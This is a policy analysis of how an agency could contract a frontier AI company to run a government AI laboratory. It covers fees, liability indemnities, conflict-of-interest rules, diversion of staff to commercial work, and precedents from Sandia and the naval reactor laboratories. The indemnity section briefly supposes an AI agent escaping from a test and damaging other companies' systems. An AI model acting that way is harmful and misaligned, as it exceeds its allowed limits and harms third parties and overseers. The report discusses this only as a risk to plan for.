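But the industry official had a point about serious failures. The operator of Los Alamos lost about $57 million of its possible fee in one year after the waste accident, and its owners must have noticed. A fee also gives the operator money to cover costs the government won't repay. Lockheed Martin, for example, paid its later settlement over lobbying out of its 2014 fee. An operator with no fee has to pay such costs from its other business, which is one reason AT&T wanted so few exceptions to repayment.

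### A fee for the example laboratory

The Sandia contract sets the fee for the agency's own work in dollars and uses a percentage only for projects the laboratory does for other customers, where the fee can't exceed 0.9% of the estimated cost. If the agency applied that rate to the illustrative laboratory's whole $10 billion budget, the operator could earn up to $90 million a year. If it paid the same dollar amount as Honeywell's first-year maximum, the fee would be only 0.2% of the budget.

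Neither amount would matter much to OpenAI. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, Fortune reported in December, so it takes in $90 million roughly every 16 hours. The fee would be safe income, but a whole year's fee would cover less than 1% of OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter alone, which was $10.9 billion according to The Next Web's November report.

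The fee is better compared with what the laboratory would cost its operator. For a company with Anthropic's finances, lost profit and unreimbursed salaries came to about $868 million a year, so a $90 million fee would cover about a tenth of the cost. If the agency approved exceptions to the salary limit, only the lost profit of about $280 million would remain, and the fee would cover nearly a third of that.

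The agency could offer a higher fee. Federal law allows a fixed fee of up to 15% of the estimated cost for research work, though the Energy Department normally pays its laboratory operators far less. A fee of about 3% would cover the whole $280 million, but that is nearly 14 times Honeywell's first-year maximum and would be hard to defend in Congress.

Whatever the amount, the agency should base the fee on the work the company's staff do, not on the total budget. Much of the $10 billion would go to chips and electricity. A fee that rose with those purchases would reward the operator for planning a more expensive laboratory.

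Even a generous fee couldn't outweigh the operator's commercial temptations, so the agency has to control them with rules and inspections. If a $90 million fee were split like Honeywell's, about $26 million of it would depend on performance. If OpenAI learned something at the laboratory that raised its own revenue by just 0.1%, it would gain about $50 million a year.

The performance part of the fee would work better if it rewarded tasks that the agency can check and the company could easily neglect. These include handing over complete working copies of the weights on schedule, reporting security failures promptly and keeping promised researchers at the laboratory. The agency should be more careful about paying for high scores on published tests, because the company could train the model to do well on them without making it much more useful.

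### Which AI company could repeat AT&T's offer

AT&T could afford to manage Sandia without a fee because it was a regulated monopoly with steady profits. Its companies owned or controlled 98% of long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones in 1956, according to Watzinger and colleagues, and regulators set its prices to give it a fair return on its investment. Rivals were unlikely to take its customers while a few of its managers worked at Sandia.

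No frontier AI company is in that position, because customers can switch quickly and the leading model can change within months. A frontier AI company would also have to lend more people than AT&T did. AT&T sent 14 of its own staff to take over a working laboratory, less than 1% of the laboratory's total, whereas the illustrative laboratory needs 200 experienced people out of 1,000.

| | Could it give up a $90 million fee? | What would be harder to give |
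|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Easily; less than 0.1% of its 2025 profit | Researchers and chips that its own products need |
| Anthropic | Yes; about 1% of operating profit at its third-quarter rate | 200 people, or nearly 4% of its staff |
| OpenAI | Yes, but only with investors' money | Staff and cash while it is making large losses |

Alphabet is the frontier AI company most like AT&T. It has a very profitable main business, founders who control the votes and, like AT&T in 1949, antitrust cases that give it a reason to want the government's goodwill. OpenAI would find it hardest to run a laboratory without a fee, because every unpaid commitment adds to what it must raise from investors.

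All three could give up the fee, which is a small part of what the laboratory would cost them. An official shouldn't take an offer to work without a fee as proof of public spirit, or as a sign that the company will send its best people. The official would learn more by asking which researchers the company plans to send and for how long.

The agency should probably pay a modest fee even if a company offers to work for nothing. It could then withhold money after a blunder, as McCormack wanted, and would owe the company less gratitude.

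### The protection an AI operator would want

In 1949 the main fear was a nuclear accident. Walter Brown, Western Electric's general counsel, worried that the government's promise to cover the operator's losses might be limited to money Congress had already provided, which could be "wholly inadequate" after a disaster. The commission took the question to the Comptroller General, the official who rules on whether federal spending is legal. He didn't object to this indemnity, but recognised that claims could exceed the contract's $10 million spending limit and that Congress might have to provide more. Furman traces the legal basis to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which let the commission make contracts for the common defence and security.

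Brown's worry was reasonable, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided, unless another law allows it. An open-ended promise can therefore be invalid even if both sides meant it. *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company, Inc. versus United States of America* (Turner, 2002), a federal court opinion, deals with this problem. DuPont had sued over the cost of cleaning up pollution, relying on an open-ended indemnity in a wartime contract, and was still arguing about that promise more than half a century after the war.

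An AI operator would worry about other kinds of disaster. Someone might steal the laboratory's weights and use them to attack a hospital's computers. A model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, or an AI agent could escape from a test and damage another company's systems. The operator would want the government to pay the resulting claims and legal costs, without a cap, even if its staff had been careless. It would want this protection to cover its parent company and its chip and cloud suppliers, and to continue after the contract ended. Copyright claims over training data are less of a problem, because the law on government use already requires many of them to be brought against the government.

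Existing laws would provide only some of this:

| Source of protection | What it covers | Difficulty for an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The Energy Department's standard insurance clause | Most outsiders' claims that insurance doesn't pay | Depends on Congress having provided enough money |
| Price-Anderson Act | Nuclear accidents | Doesn't cover harm from an AI model |
| Public Law 85-804 | "Unusually hazardous" risks in work for national defence | The agency must decide that the AI risks qualify |
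| SAFETY Act | Claims after a terrorist attack involving an approved protective technology | Needs advance approval and covers only terrorism |
| A new act of Congress | Whatever Congress chooses | Could take years |

The Department of Energy's contract for Sandia includes a Price-Anderson indemnity, which covers the operator's liability for nuclear accidents, so the department is used to giving operators this kind of protection. For AI, the most useful existing law is Public Law 85-804, from 1958. It lets several agencies, including the Energy and Defense departments, indemnify contractors for more than Congress has appropriated. Like AT&T's contract, this indemnity normally excludes losses caused by the wilful misconduct or bad faith of the company's principal officials.

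The contract has to define the hazardous risks in advance. Theft of a classified military model's weights would probably qualify. A civilian laboratory that published medical research would have a weaker claim, because the law requires a connection with national defence. It is also unclear how a court would treat harm that appeared years later, after someone else had modified the model.

Contractors also have a defence that doesn't depend on a promise. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about to the government. This defence suits the helicopter escape hatch at issue in *Boyle* better than an AI model, because much of a model's behaviour comes from training and nobody writes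 precise specifications for it.

For a laboratory that trains frontier models, a special liability law would be safest. Congress could base it on the Price-Anderson Act, with a fixed amount of cover and a quick way for victims to claim compensation. Until such a law passes, the agency could use Public Law 85-804 to indemnify the contractor for defence work, and keep its most dangerous civilian experiments small.

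An indemnity also weakens the operator's reason to be careful. AT&T had no fee to lose and the government covered negligence by AT&T's staff, so the commission had to rely on the company's reputation and the threat of replacing the company. This seems to have worked well at Sandia, but an AI company would be under much more pressure to move fast.

For the illustrative laboratory, a reasonable compromise is for the operator to pay for losses caused by its own negligence up to $90 million a year, which equals its annual fee. The government would cover losses above that, but only for work the agency had ordered or approved. The company would remain fully liable for its own products, even if they used methods from the laboratory, because otherwise taxpayers would be insuring part of its commercial business.

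The agency should also watch how many near misses the operator reports. If a laboratory trains more powerful models every year but reports fewer problems, it is more likely that its staff have stopped reporting them than that the laboratory has become safer. Staff may stop because each report puts part of the fee at risk, so the agency should reduce the fee for hiding a problem but not for reporting one promptly.

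## Applying the conflict-of-interest rules

Federal contract law has rules on organizational conflicts of interest to address the risk that a laboratory's operator will favour its own business. An indemnity doesn't address this risk, because it only settles who pays for an accident. An AI company would find the rules harder to satisfy than most contractors do, because what it sells to the public is so close to what the laboratory would make.

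### The three kinds of conflict

A company has unequal access to information when the government has given it non-public information that other bidders lack and that would help it win a contract. Biased ground rules arise when a company's work on one government contract lets it influence the requirements or selection criteria for another. A company has impaired objectivity when it has a financial or other reason to give the government biased advice, for example because it is evaluating its own product.

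Unequal access and biased ground rules mainly harm other bidders, while impaired objectivity harms the government, which may act on bad advice even when nobody is bidding for a contract.

These definitions come from a rule that three agencies proposed in January 2025, in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). Unequal access covers only an advantage in winning government contracts. If an operator used a rival's secret training method to improve a chatbot it sells to the public, that would probably fall outside the definition, though it could still breach the operating contract and violate trade-secret law.

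Experience alone doesn't create a conflict. The law firm Schwabe says the proposal follows earlier decisions in accepting that a contractor gains a "natural advantage" from past work. An AI company could run the laboratory for five years, become much better at government work and use that experience to bid for other contracts. Officials would need hard facts, not just suspicion, to disqualify it.

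### The law in late 2026

The existing rule is Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. It requires contracting officers to look for conflicts early and to avoid, neutralise or mitigate significant ones before awarding a contract. It describes conflicts only in general terms. The three kinds of conflict come from decisions on bid protests, which are challenges to a contract award, usually by a losing bidder. The subpart contains no standard clauses, so several agencies wrote their own.

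Officials proposed a fuller rule in April 2011 but withdrew it ten years later. In December 2022 Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which requires the regulation to include definitions, examples and model clauses. The January 2025 proposal was meant to carry out that act. It would move the rules on organizational conflicts of interest to Part 3, which covers business ethics, and add five standard provisions and clauses.

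The rewriting of the whole regulation then delayed the proposal. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* says the interim version of Part 3 left the proposal out and officials promised a policy later. They intend to address it in a separate rulemaking, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*, and the government's regulatory agenda in the Federal Register (2025) still listed the proposal that September. The interim version of Part 9 made mostly minor changes and kept all existing provisions and clauses.

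Officials formally proposed a permanent Part 3 in June 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Second Quarter 2026 Government Contracts Policy and Regulatory Review*, 2026) and a permanent Part 9 in September. An official setting up a laboratory in December 2026 would therefore still work under Subpart 9.5 or an agency's interim version of it. The 2025 proposal is a good guide to how officials think about conflicts, but it isn't law.

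The delay matters for AI because an agency choosing among a handful of frontier companies, all of them selling AI, might well want to use the proposed rule. According to the Federal Register notice, existing decisions require the contracting officer to find that a conflict has been adequately mitigated. Under the proposal, the officer could instead accept some impaired objectivity if the benefit of hiring the company outweighed the risk and the agency could manage the remaining risk. The officer could never accept an unfair competitive advantage in this way. Until the proposal becomes law, an agency that can't mitigate a conflict needs a waiver from its head or a senior official.

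### The Energy Department's clause and the Sandia plan

The Energy Department's own conflict-of-interest clause, 952.209-72, prohibits a contractor from using non-public information from its work for private purposes without permission. The contractor also can't bid for department contracts that stem directly from that work for a number of years set by the contracting officer. It normally can't advise the department on its own products either. If the contractor breaks these terms, the department can end the contract and disqualify it from related work.

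However, the clause's restrictions on later work don't stop a contractor from selling its standard commercial products to the government. This exception would be very useful to an AI company, because nearly everything it sells is a standard commercial product. An agency should consider narrowing the exception for products that use the laboratory's results.

The Department of Energy's contract for Sandia adds a conflict management plan, which the agency must approve. The plan binds the operator, its parent and its affiliates, and nobody can depart from it without the contracting officer's advance written approval. The operator must update its disclosures every year from 1 November. If the relevant facts change between updates, it must notify the officer as soon as it knows and give a full account within 60 days.

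The rules must bind the parent company, because the people with the strongest commercial motives work there. The 60-day limit is too long for AI, since a company could sign a cloud deal and release a new model in that time. Ten days would be more reasonable.

### What officials have accepted

GAO also decides bid protests, and it upheld one in *Aetna Government Health Plans* (1995). A consulting firm that helped the government evaluate bids for a military health insurance contract was affiliated with a subcontractor on the winning team. GAO reasoned that a firewall, or information barrier, could help with unequal access to information but was virtually irrelevant to impaired objectivity, because it would not remove the firm's interest in the outcome.

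Two 2006 GAO decisions, both called *Alion Science & Technology*, show how an agency can satisfy the conflict-of-interest rules. The Defense Department had hired ITT to give engineering advice on the use of the radio spectrum, although ITT also made equipment that used it. GAO upheld Alion's first protest because officials hadn't properly examined how much of the work could affect ITT's products or its competitors'. GAO denied Alion's second protest after officials did a detailed analysis and approved a plan for subcontractors behind a firewall to do the affected work.

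An agency can therefore hire a company with a serious conflict if it can identify the affected tasks and give them to someone else. But GAO asks only whether the officials' judgement was reasonable, so the second decision doesn't prove that ITT's advice was unbiased.

The main remedies suit different conflicts:

| Remedy | Where it works best | Main weakness for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | Unequal access to information | Researchers can't forget what they have read |
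| Outside decision-maker | Impaired objectivity | The outsider needs its own experts |
| Exclusion from later contracts | Biased ground rules | Doesn't affect sales to the public |
| Sale of a business | Any conflict that the business causes | The business may be the whole company |
| Waiver | A conflict that nothing else can fix | The conflict remains |

### Testing a rival's model

Suppose the agency asks the illustrative $10-billion-a-year laboratory whether a rival's new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and will use the answer to decide whether to buy the model. The operator's objectivity would be impaired, because its parent could win the sale if the rival's model fails the evaluation. Subpart 9.5 already forbids hiring a contractor to evaluate a competitor's offers without proper safeguards.

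The operator could be too lenient rather than too harsh. If its parent company's model had the same weakness as the model being evaluated, the operator would have a reason to go easy on both.

The agency could fix the tests and pass marks in advance. The 2025 proposal similarly recommends defining the work so that it doesn't call for subjective judgement. This would be enough for simple tests. But when testers look for a dangerous ability, the result depends on how hard they try to bring it out, and a team that stops early can truthfully report that it found nothing.

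An outside tester is a better remedy, as in *Alion*. A separately owned second laboratory with $500 million a year could test both the operator's models and its rivals'. Fifty specialists at Anthropic's average pay would cost about $64 million a year, or 13% of the laboratory's budget. The remedy would work only if the laboratory employed these specialists itself, because if it had to borrow the operator's researchers, the operator's own people would still be making the judgement.

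The agency could check for bias by having both laboratories test some of the same models without seeing each other's results. If the operator repeatedly rated its parent's models as safer than the second laboratory did, and rivals' models as more dangerous, the agency should stop using the operator's tests for buying decisions.

### Seeing rivals' confidential methods

Suppose three rivals of the operator's parent company give the agency their training records so that the laboratory can look for security weaknesses, and the operator's staff read the records. If the parent later bids against those rivals for a defence contract, it has unequal access to information.

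The Energy Department's ban on private use would still apply even if the parent used the records only to improve its commercial products. The Sandia contract also bars the operator from using other companies' confidential information for its own purposes, or sharing it, without written permission. This restriction does not cover information that is already public or becomes public through no fault of the operator.

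An information barrier is the obvious remedy. Schwabe says that under the proposed rule a barrier can include separate organisations and workspaces, limits on access to buildings and computers, nondisclosure agreements and independent pay systems. But pay wouldn't really be independent for researchers who still held shares in the parent company.

The barrier is likely to fail if the same few people work on both sides. A researcher who learns how a rival halved its training costs will still remember the idea after returning the files, and may not notice when it influences a later decision. The rival would also find that influence very hard to prove.

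The agency could bar anyone who reads the records from working on the parent's model development for a year. If this applied to 20 of the laboratory's 200 researchers from the parent, and the parent's profit fell in proportion, the parent would lose about $28 million. That is less than a third of a $90 million fee, so the parent might agree. But it would be tempted to choose people it could easily spare, who might not be the best at finding security weaknesses.

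Idaho National Laboratory uses separate teams for competing reactor designers. An AI laboratory could do the same only if it had enough specialists. The 2025 proposal also suggests giving every bidder the same information, which would remove the unequal access but disclose the secrets that rivals wanted to protect.

The best solution is for the operator never to receive its rivals' records. The second laboratory could read them and tell the operator only what it needs to know to fix a problem. If rivals started sending vaguer records or missing deadlines, the agency should ask whether they had stopped trusting the barrier between the operator and their records.

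### Advising on standards for its own products

An agency might ask the operator how much testing a company should do before it releases a powerful model. The operator's staff would probably know more about this than most officials, but the operator's parent company would have to follow the standard too, so this is a case of impaired objectivity. The 2025 proposal includes the example of a contractor that helps write policies or regulatory procedures that may later apply to it or an affiliate.

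A biased operator could recommend weak standards that are cheap to meet, or strict ones that its parent already meets but smaller competitors can't afford to meet.

If the standard also became a requirement in a government purchase, the operator would have a "biased ground rules" conflict as well. The agency could then exclude the operator and its affiliates from the contract, but under the proposal the exclusion would have to end on a set date or after a specific event. Exclusion would also do little to remove the motive to skew the standard, because losing a $200 million contract would cost OpenAI less than half a percent of one year's revenue, while a favourable standard could help it throughout the private market.

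Selling the affected business would remove the motive, but for OpenAI or Anthropic that would mean selling nearly the whole company. Alphabet could in theory sell its AI business and keep the rest, but then it would no longer be a frontier AI company.

This conflict is easier to manage than the previous two, even when few people have the expertise, because the researchers can give their advice openly and someone else can decide. The agency should ask several companies for advice, as the 2025 proposal recommends, publish the answers, and have its own staff or a separate standards body write the final text. Those staff must be able to tell when an argument is self-serving, so the agency needs some experts of its own. It should closely examine any threshold that the operator's newest model only just passes.

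### Buying computing from its own investor

The illustrative laboratory might have to rent chips while the government builds its computing site. As the operator, Anthropic could choose Amazon or Google, and OpenAI could choose Microsoft. Either company would have impaired objectivity in comparing offers, because it would be spending the government's money with a firm whose goodwill it needs.

If the laboratory spent half its budget on rented chips and overpaid for them by 5%, the government would lose $250 million a year, nearly three times a $90 million fee.

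A plan like Sandia's might not bind the investor. Under the Energy Department's clause, two companies are affiliates only if one controls the other or a third party controls both. Microsoft, Amazon and Google don't clearly control the AI companies they have invested in, so they may not count as affiliates. Google Cloud, by contrast, is an affiliate of Google DeepMind because Alphabet controls both. The operating contract should therefore cover the operator's dealings with specific cloud firms by name, whether or not they are affiliates.

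The simplest remedy is for the agency to buy the computing itself and give the operator access. Researchers would still have to explain what they need, because their software may run well only on certain chips. But they wouldn't have to compare prices or choose the supplier, so the remedy can work even if the same people also advise the parent company.

They could still bias the choice by asking for something that only the investor sells. The agency should have them describe the work the chips must do rather than name a product, and pay an independent engineer to check the description. If the operator's investor is always the only firm that can meet the laboratory's requirements, the requirements are probably part of the problem. A waiver might be reasonable for a short rental when no other supplier has enough chips, but it should have an end date and a maximum price.

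### Whether the laboratory could be an FFRDC

The rules for federally funded research and development centres are stricter than Subpart 9.5, because they require a centre to be free of organizational conflicts, not just to mitigate them. It isn't obvious that a laboratory run by a company that sells AI to the public could meet this condition.

On one view, a frontier AI company couldn't run a government-owned laboratory under these rules. The laboratory and its parent company would do nearly the same work with many of the same people, so conflicts would come up constantly. Under the rewritten ban on using privileged information to compete, the company would also find it hard to prove that nothing its researchers learned at the laboratory had reached its products. A waiver under Subpart 9.5 might not help, because Part 35 separately imposes the duty to be free of conflicts.

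On the other view, the rules require only that the agency manage the conflicts, and the duty applies to the centre, not to everything its parent does. Sandia is an FFRDC, and its contract requires a conflict management plan, which would make little sense if every potential conflict disqualified an operator. An older example is General Electric, which ran a government reactor laboratory while it built its own reactor business.

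The disagreement is mostly about whether "free from" conflicts means that none may arise or that none may remain after the agency has dealt with them. The second reading fits the government's practice better. But Sandia is a fairly easy case, because Honeywell doesn't sell nuclear weapons to the public. An AI company would sell products closely related to the laboratory's main product, so a plan that works for Honeywell might leave far too much of the AI company's conflict unresolved.

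The rules probably don't bar an AI company from running an FFRDC, but they should keep it away from certain tasks. The agency could write standards and buy the chips itself, and have a second laboratory test rivals' models and read their secrets. The operator would then mainly train models for the government and help officials use them.

An agency could also use a management and operating contract without FFRDC status, as the Energy Department does at the Kansas City weapon parts factory. This would avoid the argument over the phrase "free from", but the laboratory would lose its special access to government and suppliers' data. Subpart 9.5 and the Energy Department's clause would still apply.

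A losing bidder would have a strong reason to protest. A timely protest normally stops work on the contract until GAO decides, which can take up to 100 days. The agency should therefore finish its analysis of conflicts before it chooses an operator. Its request for bids should list the tasks the operator won't be allowed to do, so that companies can object before anyone has won.

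## Running public work beside a commercial business

An operator could follow every conflict-of-interest rule and still do the government's work badly. The rules mainly cover advice, bids and confidential information, so they don't stop a company from moving its best researchers to a product that is about to launch. A limit on selling to the laboratory, like the one AT&T accepted at Sandia, doesn't stop this either. An AI company would be constantly tempted to do it, because the laboratory and the products would need the same people, chips and ideas.

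### How the public work could slip

Staff are the resource the laboratory is most likely to lose to the company's commercial business. In the illustrative $10-billion-a-year laboratory, the company supplies 200 of the 1,000 staff. Suppose it takes back 30 of them in the first year to rescue a late product and sends 30 recent recruits instead. The company is still supplying the 200 people it promised, but the laboratory may have lost most of those who had led a large training run. The agency should keep a list of people with that experience and record how long each one stays, where they go and who replaces them. Some turnover is normal, but if the laboratory loses senior people twice as fast as the parent company's own research teams do, the company is probably putting its products first.

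Chips are easier to track, because data centres log their use. If the laboratory rents chips from its parent or a cloud partner, the agency can compare the chip hours promised with those delivered and check whether shortfalls come just before product launches. On a government-owned site, the company can't take the chips, but they may sit idle if it reassigns the people who know how to use them.

Discoveries made with public money can end up in a company's products before the government learns of them. The Energy Department's usual data clause may allow this. Suppose the staff find a way to cut training costs by 20%. The parent company could use it in a product within weeks, while the laboratory waits for its next scheduled training run and the agency learns of it from an annual report. The agency could require a register that records the dates of each discovery's first successful test, report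 to the agency, first use in a laboratory model and first use in a product. Only the company knows when it first used a discovery in a product, so an independent engineer would need the right to inspect its training code.

A company can also delay results that would hurt its sales. If the laboratory found that a common training method made models easier to misuse, and the parent company's main product relied on that method, managers could keep asking for more checks, each of which might sound reasonable. To catch this, the agency could have researchers register important experiments before they start, then compare how long it takes to report results that help and hurt the parent company. If favorable results took 20 days and unfavorable ones took 60, the operator should have to explain the gap. There might be an innocent explanation, since surprising results need more checking. The agency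 should also ask about registered experiments that never produce a report.

Finally, competitors' launches could determine the laboratory's timetable. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a think tank paper on commercial incentives, quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report that competition may force companies to trade off faster releases against work on reducing risks. Even if nobody sells the laboratory's models, the parent company could borrow the laboratory's testers to release a product sooner. The agency should set the tests for each model in advance and count how many the operator drops or shortens in the month after a competitor's release.

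Companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from public release after the model found a dangerous number of unknown security flaws in software. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious customers than consumers are, so a company that sells mainly to businesses and governments has a commercial reason to be careful. CNAS is more worried about models that companies use only internally, because outsiders see little of them. Many of a government laboratory's models would also be hidden from outsiders.

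The agency should start collecting these figures in the laboratory's first month. Otherwise it won't know what normal looks like when something changes.

### General Electric and Westinghouse

The closest precedent is the early nuclear industry. General Electric ran the Hanford plutonium plant from 1946 to 1964, according to the Arms Control Association. It also ran the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory in New York state, which opened in 1946 to support Hanford's chemical work, according to the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory (KAPL)*. Its rival Westinghouse ran the Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh. Both laboratories designed ship reactors for the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission while General Electric and Westinghouse built businesses selling reactors to electricity companies.

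Hanford is a weak test of whether a company can run public work beside a commercial business, because only the government bought plutonium for weapons. Knolls and Bettis are better tests, because submarine reactors have a lot in common with power station reactors.

Hyman Rickover, the naval officer in charge of the reactor programme, held posts in both the Navy and the commission. *Nuclear Navy*, the commission's official history, reports that he wanted Knolls to work only on naval reactors (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974). General Electric had set up the laboratory for broader nuclear research and was still resisting after five years of argument. In April 1953 the company put Knolls under Francis McCune, whose main job was to develop commercial power reactors. Rickover and McCune then argued over how many engineers to recruit for Knolls.

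In 1956 McCune offered to pay a quarter of the cost of a study of ship reactors if General Electric could choose the staff and direct the work alone. Rickover opposed this and accused the company of trying to move its best engineers from Knolls to commercial projects. The Navy paid for the study anyway. The study recommended a gas-cooled reactor, a type that Rickover's staff had already rejected, and they put an end to the idea in late 1958.

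Knolls was slow. Its first submarine prototype began operating more than two years after Westinghouse's. Its next design was still almost entirely on paper after two years. By the time the submarine *Triton* went to sea with that reactor in 1959, the Navy no longer needed the radar mission it had built the ship for.

But it is hard to tell how much the company's commercial plans contributed to this. The first Knolls prototype used liquid sodium as a coolant, which is much harder to handle than the water Westinghouse used. Hewlett and Duncan attribute the later delay to Knolls's inexperience with water-cooled reactors and the difficulty of turning a research laboratory into an engineering centre. The accusation about engineers came from Rickover, who was fighting General Electric for control of the laboratory, so it isn't independent evidence.

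Westinghouse, which ran Bettis, had commercial ambitions too, but Bettis did much better than Knolls. Its first prototype was ready four years after design work began, and one of its later designs became the standard reactor for the submarine fleet. In 1953 Westinghouse set up a department to make reactor equipment commercially, and kept it completely independent of Bettis. At General Electric, the same executive was responsible for both Knolls and the commercial reactors. Keeping the two businesses separate may have helped Bettis, but we can't prove that by comparing just two laboratories that worked on different technologies.

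Westinghouse did divert people at least once. In the summer of 1959, it moved several key staff from Bettis to a new laboratory for space projects without telling Rickover. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990) reports that Rickover accused the company of siphoning off people the government had trained at unique facilities, and complained to the commission and to Congress. Westinghouse reversed the move, but Rickover still took a new reactor project away from Bettis and gave it to Knolls.

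### How Rickover held the companies to the work

Rickover's Washington office approved the laboratories' key technical appointments and followed their work in detail. When something went wrong, he held the laboratory's director or the company's president personally responsible. He reluctantly accepted that a company could move its own staff, but it had to consult the programme first and offer qualified replacements for approval. The replacements had to agree to stay for several years.

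Rickover also had both companies set up separate purchasing departments for naval reactors, Westinghouse in 1956 and General Electric in 1959. Because Bettis was already short of engineers, Westinghouse's department took only six from there at first and hired most of the others elsewhere.

Having two laboratories let Rickover credibly threaten to move work from one to the other. In 1955 his staff seriously considered moving the slow Knolls project to Bettis, and one of them thought Bettis could do it faster and more cheaply. Rickover left it at Knolls, partly to develop a competitor to Westinghouse. Four years later, Knolls was able to take over work from Bettis quickly. The prototype for that project was planned for 1963 but didn't start up until September 1965. Duncan blames manufacturing problems, a fire at a supplier and a strike rather than the transfer, but moving the work after three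 years at Bettis probably didn't help.

An AI agency could easily copy the rule on replacements. For example, the company could recall a senior researcher only after the agency had accepted a substitute who agreed to stay for two years. Such a rule wouldn't stop people from resigning, so the agency should also interview those who leave. The threat would be harder to copy. A second laboratory with $500 million a year could take over some research projects, but it couldn't train frontier models in the operator's place.

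### What the companies gained

General Electric was using its naval work in advertising by 1955. In an advertisement in the General Electric Review (1955), it boasted of its part in "America's first commercial generation of electricity by nuclear energy". The electricity almost certainly came from a small generator attached to the Navy's prototype reactor, which Hewlett and Duncan credit with the first commercial distribution of nuclear power that summer.

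The larger gains came later, after the commission put Rickover in charge of building the country's first full-scale nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, and chose Westinghouse to develop the reactor. Westinghouse went on to sell power stations with the same basic type of reactor, cooled by water under pressure. Suppliers that had learned to make fuel, pumps and pressure vessels for the Navy were ready to make them for electricity companies. The naval programme also trained thousands of engineers and technicians, and Hewlett and Duncan doubt that the industry could have grown as fast in the 1960s without them.

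Much of this was deliberate and helped other firms too. The programme produced a dozen technical handbooks. In 1955 the commission declassified most information on how to make zirconium, a metal used in reactor fuel, which made it easier to attract new suppliers. Zirconium's price fell from several hundred dollars a pound before 1950 to less than $4 in some cases by the 1960s. A company could also profit from public research without operating the laboratory that did it. General Electric mostly sold boiling-water reactors, a type that grew out of research at Argonne, a government laboratory that it didn't run.

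When the AI laboratory makes an unclassified discovery that its parent company wants to use in a product, the agency could release it to other American companies on the same day. The parent would still have a head start, because its staff would understand the method better, but it would have less reason to steer the laboratory towards discoveries that only it could sell.

Hewlett and Duncan conclude that Rickover largely succeeded in imposing personal responsibility at Bettis but had only limited success at Knolls, even after many years. They are sympathetic to Rickover, who suggested the book and opened the programme's files to them, though they kept control of its conclusions. They also mention the criticism that the programme's focus on water-cooled reactors may have held back designs that used fuel more economically. In 1974 they thought it too early to judge, but doubted that the alternatives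 could have produced as many working power stations.

The nuclear record supports a fairly modest version of the worry about AI companies. Companies with commercial plans sometimes take people from public work, and officials may not find out until afterwards. But Westinghouse did the Navy's work very well under a demanding sponsor while also running a commercial business.

### The case for mixing commercial and public work

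Some people would argue that an AI laboratory needs close ties to a commercial business. The fullest version of this argument draws on jhallard's account of how frontier AI companies stay ahead.

Revenue from popular products increases a company's valuation and helps it raise more money for chips, data and staff. A laboratory run by such a company can therefore use methods that cost far more than $10 billion to develop. This is a good reason to hire a company with a commercial business, but not to let the same researchers work on both the products and the laboratory. The company might also neglect the laboratory, because its investors expect their return from the products.

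User feedback also improves the models, partly because users run into unusual problems that no tester would have thought of. An operator that lost this feedback might build worse models. But the laboratory could start from a model that the parent company has already trained on users' conversations, so it wouldn't need the conversations themselves, which privacy terms might prevent the company from sharing. Chatbot users' preferences also help little with some government work, such as research on how plutonium ages.

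Most of the daily work at a frontier AI company is programming, so a better coding model helps the staff finish the next model sooner. jhallard thinks this is the most important advantage. A laboratory with separate staff could still share it if the contract required the parent company to give the laboratory its best internal tools on the same day the company's own researchers got them. The agency could check this by comparing the versions each group uses.

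This argument implies that an operator cut off from products would soon fall behind. jhallard imagines the government forcing a company to hand over a single model. Rivals would have a better one within three months, and within a year the government's model might be worse than what skilled hobbyists could run at home. This is a thought experiment, and a laboratory that kept training new models would fall behind more slowly. jhallard also accepts that some military users care more about reliability than about the newest model. A lag of a few months would matter much more in cyberwarfare.

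The strongest argument for sharing staff is that researchers who worked on both products and public models would pass on unwritten know-how. Completely separating commercial and public staff would therefore do real harm, but the laboratory could get much of the benefit of sharing by exchanging a few people at planned times. Classified work would also limit that benefit, because researchers couldn't discuss it with colleagues who lacked clearance.

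### Three degrees of separation

The laboratory in this example could share staff with its parent company, have its own staff, or be completely separate from the commercial business. The delays in the table are rough guesses.

| | Shared staff | Separate staff | Full split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | 400 researchers spend half their time at the laboratory | 200 researchers move to the laboratory's subsidiary full time | The 200 researchers form an independent company |
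| Cost in capability | Little at first | Models up to about three months behind the parent's | Six months to a year behind, and perhaps more later |
| Gain in control | Very little | The agency can see who works for it and who leaves | No parent can take back people or delay results |
| Main remaining problem | Nobody can measure attention | Staff may hope to return to the parent | The new company may want products of its own |

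If the company and the laboratory shared staff, a product deadline could do the laboratory a lot of damage without anyone leaving. If the 400 researchers cut their time there from 50% to 40%, the laboratory would lose the equivalent of 40 full-time people, a fifth of its experienced staff. Timesheets might not show this, because people can record laboratory hours while thinking about the product. A laboratory that shared staff this way would also struggle to qualify as an FFRDC.

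Separate staff would cost the company more, about $280 million a year in lost profit on the earlier estimate. How much capability the laboratory would lose depends mostly on what the parent company must share. If the company had to hand over each new model within three months of finishing it, the laboratory's starting model would never be more than three months out of date. Exchanging about 20 of the 200 researchers each year would keep their knowledge current. The exchange dates should be fixed in advance so that the company can't use the exchange to staff a launch.

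A full split would remove the parent's influence, but also its money, tools and users. Without exceptions to the government's limit on the salaries it reimburses, the new company would have to find up to $588 million a year and would have no parent to guarantee its performance. It would be a team of former AI company employees rather than a frontier AI company with a commercial business. A split might suit a laboratory that mainly tests models, because independence matters more there than having the newest methods.

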